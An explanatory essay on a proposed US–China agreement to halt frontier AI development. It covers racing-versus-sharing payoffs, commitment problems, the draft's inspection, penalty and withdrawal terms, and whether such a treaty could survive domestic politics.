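Suppose AGI is worth 100, and two countries can either divide that or race for all of it. Racing subtracts 10 from each country's payoff and carries a 20% chance of a catastrophe that leaves nothing. If the leader has a 70% chance of winning, its expected payoff from racing is 0.8 × 0.7 × 100 − 10, or 46, and its rival's is 14. An even split gives each country 50, so both prefer to split.

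| Leader's chance of winning | Value of racing to the leader | Value of racing to the rival | Leader's share in deals that suit both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 30 | 30 to 70 |
| 70% | 46 | 14 | 46 to 86 |
| 90% | 62 | −2 | 62 to 100 |

If the leader's chance of winning rises to 90%, racing is worth 62 to it, so it refuses the same even split. It would refuse at any chance above 75%.

Racing wastes 40 of the 100 whatever the odds, so some division is always better for both countries. But the rival can't rely on the division lasting. Suppose the two agree on an even split now, but both expect the leader's chance to reach 90% in two years. The leader could then demand new terms, and the rival, which would by then expect a net loss from racing, might have to accept almost nothing. If the rival foresees this, it may prefer to race today, which is worth 14 to it. Even if the leader sincerely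 intends to share, it can't commit itself now to doing so later. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

Fearon interprets the worry about relative gains as a problem of this kind. Tit-for-tat may not solve it, because a country that has fallen behind may no longer be able to retaliate effectively. But he adds that the worry blocks a deal only if the two sides can't divide the gains without upsetting the balance between them.

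They could also choose a split that both would prefer to racing in every row of the table, such as 65 for the leader and 35 for the rival. No fixed split would hold, though, if their positions reversed completely and the rival became the 90% favourite. The split they would accept also depends on how dangerous they believe racing is. If both countries put the chance of catastrophe at 40%, racing would be worth only 44 to a leader with a 90% chance of winning, and it would accept an even split again.

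An uneven split is harder to enforce, because the side with the smaller share has less to lose by cheating. In Fearon's model, suppose cooperation is worth 1 a year in total, a side that cheats gains 1.5 a year until the other responds, and each side loses 0.25 a year if the deal collapses. If both discount the future at 50% a year, an even split holds as long as each can detect and answer cheating within about 13 months. With an 80–20 split, they have only about seven months, so a leader that insists on a bigger share needs faster verification.

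### The November 2025 draft

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would try to prevent such shifts by halting frontier development. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls it one example of an agreement to prohibit superintelligence, and the drafters describe its numbers as best guesses. Besides the limits on training, chips and research described earlier, the agreement sets out how members would make decisions, settle disputes and leave.

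The Executive Council, which would start with only the United States and China, would make decisions by consensus. A technical body would run the daily work, but either country could veto its proposals. The technical body's director-general could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. The Council could invite other members to its debates without giving them a vote, and it could amend the agreement without their consent. The Council's members would pay the regular budget.

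Each country would have 120 days to bring every cluster above the 16-chip limit into a declared facility. A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either could refuse. The developer would have to hand over its code and data for review beforehand and use only methods on an approved list. If inspectors couldn't tell what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Military and other sensitive sites could have less intrusive checks.

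A member accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could order up to 20 "challenge inspections" a year in any one country, each with access to the suspicious site within 24 hours. If it found a violation, it could require more monitoring, take away hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes.

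A member with credible evidence could also take such action alone as a last resort, even against a country outside the agreement. It would have to announce its purpose and stop once the threat ended, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. Abecassis, one of the drafters, presents the agreement as a defensive military coalition.

The draft's consensus rule would make it much easier for the Council to discipline other countries than either of its founders. China could block a challenge inspection in China, and the United States could block a finding that it had broken the rules. Each would still have its inspectors at the other's declared sites, its own intelligence and the threat to leave or attack.

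### Objections and replies

People who would prefer slow, supervised AI development think the draft is too strict. They argue that stronger models could help researchers make AI safe, and that a ban would delay this work. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can predict when a model will become dangerous, and that the early AGI systems doing the safety research might be unsafe. If developers stopped only after building a dangerous model, an agreement would have to control its use as well as further training.

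They call restrictions on research regrettable but necessary. They cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, and that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut it about sevenfold. These estimates explain why a weaker ban would allow dangerous progress, but they don't show how much the world would lose under the stronger one.

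The draft also leaves open what would end the halt. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions such as a years-long record of solving the problem of controlling AI. A government that might have to wait decades would probably want more precise conditions.

Critics doubt that anyone could enforce the agreement, citing hidden chips and secret laboratories. The drafters answer that large data centres are hard to hide and that the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers. They concede that a small team working on a different approach to AI might escape notice. They also thought it was not obvious that the models of August 2025 could do much to advance AI research by themselves. If newer models can, limits on training will no longer be enough.

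In the version published in conference proceedings in July 2026, Scher and colleagues still describe the plan as technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but they acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

The draft also concentrates power in two countries. Scher and colleagues reply that both would have an outsized say in any AI agreement, that a small Council can act quickly, and that it could admit more members later. They model the Council on the IAEA's Board of Governors, but that board has 35 members and can take most decisions by majority. Smaller countries might accept less influence in return for safety and access to chips. The Netherlands and Taiwan could ask for more, since the Council would need their help to track new chips.

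### Votes, benefits and penalties

| Term | Option | Attraction | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | A veto for each leading power | Nobody can outvote either of them | Each can block action against itself |
| Votes | Majority or weighted voting | Members can still decide when they disagree | A power that loses an important vote may leave |
| Benefits | Use of a model in its owner's data centre | The owner can end access if the user cheats | The user stays dependent on the owner |
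| Benefits | A copy of the model's weights | The recipient keeps it whatever happens | Nobody can take it back |
| Penalties | Small and automatic | Officials can apply them quickly | A rich country may simply pay |
| Penalties | Severe, by political decision | They could outweigh a large gain from cheating | Governments may not dare to use them |

The two powers would probably insist on vetoes, because Forethought's weighted votes would leave China in a permanent minority and WAICO's majority rule could do the same to the United States. Under the draft, existing limits stay in force when the two disagree, so neither country can loosen them or permanently tighten them alone. Since better methods make a fixed limit less strict over time, a country that wanted looser limits could veto every change and wait. Negotiators could prevent this by making the limit fall each year unless both powers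 voted to stop it.

Inspections need a different rule. The INF Treaty on missiles gave each side a yearly quota of short-notice inspections that the other could not refuse. The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections, and these could become a similar right that needs no Council vote. The two powers would lose their veto over inspections, where it does most harm, but could keep it for policy decisions. The Soviet Union moved towards a similar division during the dispute over the Baruch Plan, when it kept its veto over punishments but not over the inspectors' daily work.

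The draft offers members few shared benefits. They could use approved chips and existing models, but none would get access to another country's models without the owner's permission. The United States would therefore keep the best models, and China could not train new ones to match them. China would probably want something in return.

Washington could easily grant China access through American data centres, but could withdraw it once it no longer needed China's restraint. Giving China a copy of the weights would solve that problem but would be dangerous for the United States if the agreement collapsed. The two countries could instead put a copy in a third country, in a facility that neither could close or empty by itself, though both would have to trust the host.

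Reviewing the shares regularly might also keep the stronger country from leaving, and Fearon notes that some international bodies plan for such renegotiation. But if each review gave more to whichever country was stronger, both would have a reason to build up their strength beforehand. The draft schedules a review conference every three years but doesn't give it power to change the terms.

Penalties deter only if governments are likely to use them. A penalty of 10 with an 80% chance of being applied deters cheating more than a penalty of 100 with a 5% chance, because the expected loss is 8 rather than 5. A body could make a small penalty likely by, for example, automatically reducing a country's chip allowance when the country files its inventory late. The draft lists penalties of increasing severity but doesn't match them to particular violations. It would be hard to credibly threaten the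 United States or China with military strikes, the most severe penalty, because both have nuclear weapons.

### How could a body prevent a sudden exit?

A member could leave the draft agreement with 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Before leaving, it would have to surrender or disable all its larger AI clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It could still face Protective Actions.

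Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond those they found in earlier treaties. They also note that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions. A great power that had decided to race would have little reason to give up its chips first. If it ignored the notice period, the remaining members would have almost no time to respond. At the speed assumed earlier, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would pass the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours.

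The drafters mention stronger safeguards, including switches that would let each power permanently shut down the other's clusters, or chips that need regular approval from several countries to keep working. With monthly approvals, a departing country's chips would stop within a month. But Washington could also use such a lock in an unrelated crisis, such as one over Taiwan, and Beijing has already objected to the possibility that Nvidia's chips could be shut down remotely. Requiring the owner's consent to a shutdown would prevent abuse but make the lock useless against a country that wanted to leave.

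Members could also keep fewer chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that if countries dismantled their AI chips and chip factories, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild its own. They decided against dismantling because the world would lose the safe uses of existing AI.

A gentler approach is to give members benefits that they lose if they leave. In the earlier example, a leader with a 90% chance of winning gets 50 from an even split and 62 from racing. Extra benefits worth more than 12 would persuade it to stay.

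### Would the promise last at home?

An agreement also has to survive changes of government. Under the US Constitution, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 of the 100 senators can always block one. The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. A president can avoid the two-thirds requirement by seeking a simple majority in both houses of Congress, as Richard Nixon did for the 1972 interim limits on missile launchers, or by making an executive agreement alone.

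A president can move fastest by acting alone, but a successor can undo the result just as fast. Barack Obama concluded the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran without a Senate vote, and Donald Trump left it in 2018. Ratification gives a promise more political weight but does not guarantee it will last. The Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to five in 1988, and Trump withdrew from it in 2019 without asking the Senate. Congress could pass a law making withdrawal harder, as it did for NATO in 2023.

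If each new US president had an 85% chance of keeping an AI agreement, the agreement would have only a 44% chance of surviving five changes of president. Beijing might therefore ask for benefits early and postpone any step it could not reverse.

China can ratify agreements more easily. The Standing Committee of its legislature approved the WAICO agreement less than four months after the signing. But the Communist Party controls the legislature, so the same leaders could abandon an agreement with little public debate, and foreign governments would have less warning.

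Both governments would have to make private companies comply. In the United States, Congress would probably need to pass a law, as it did in 1998 to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to American firms. Scher and colleagues suggest that the government could take over chips, since the Constitution allows it to seize private property for public use if it compensates the owners. They would let large data centres stay privately owned under inspection, and point out that federal inspectors already work permanently at every commercial nuclear power plant.

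Restrictions on research might be harder to defend in court. American law treats some nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether blocking publication violated freedom of speech. Companies and scientists could raise the same objection to a ban on AI research.

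Chinese leaders have more direct power over companies. In November 2020, regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's share sale two days before trading was due to begin. But control over a famous company does not guarantee control over thousands of small ones. In 2018, scientists reported rising emissions of CFC-11, a chemical banned under the Montreal Protocol, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Foreign monitoring had revealed a violation that Beijing had either missed or failed to stop. Emissions fell after the authorities cracked down, and the treaty survived.
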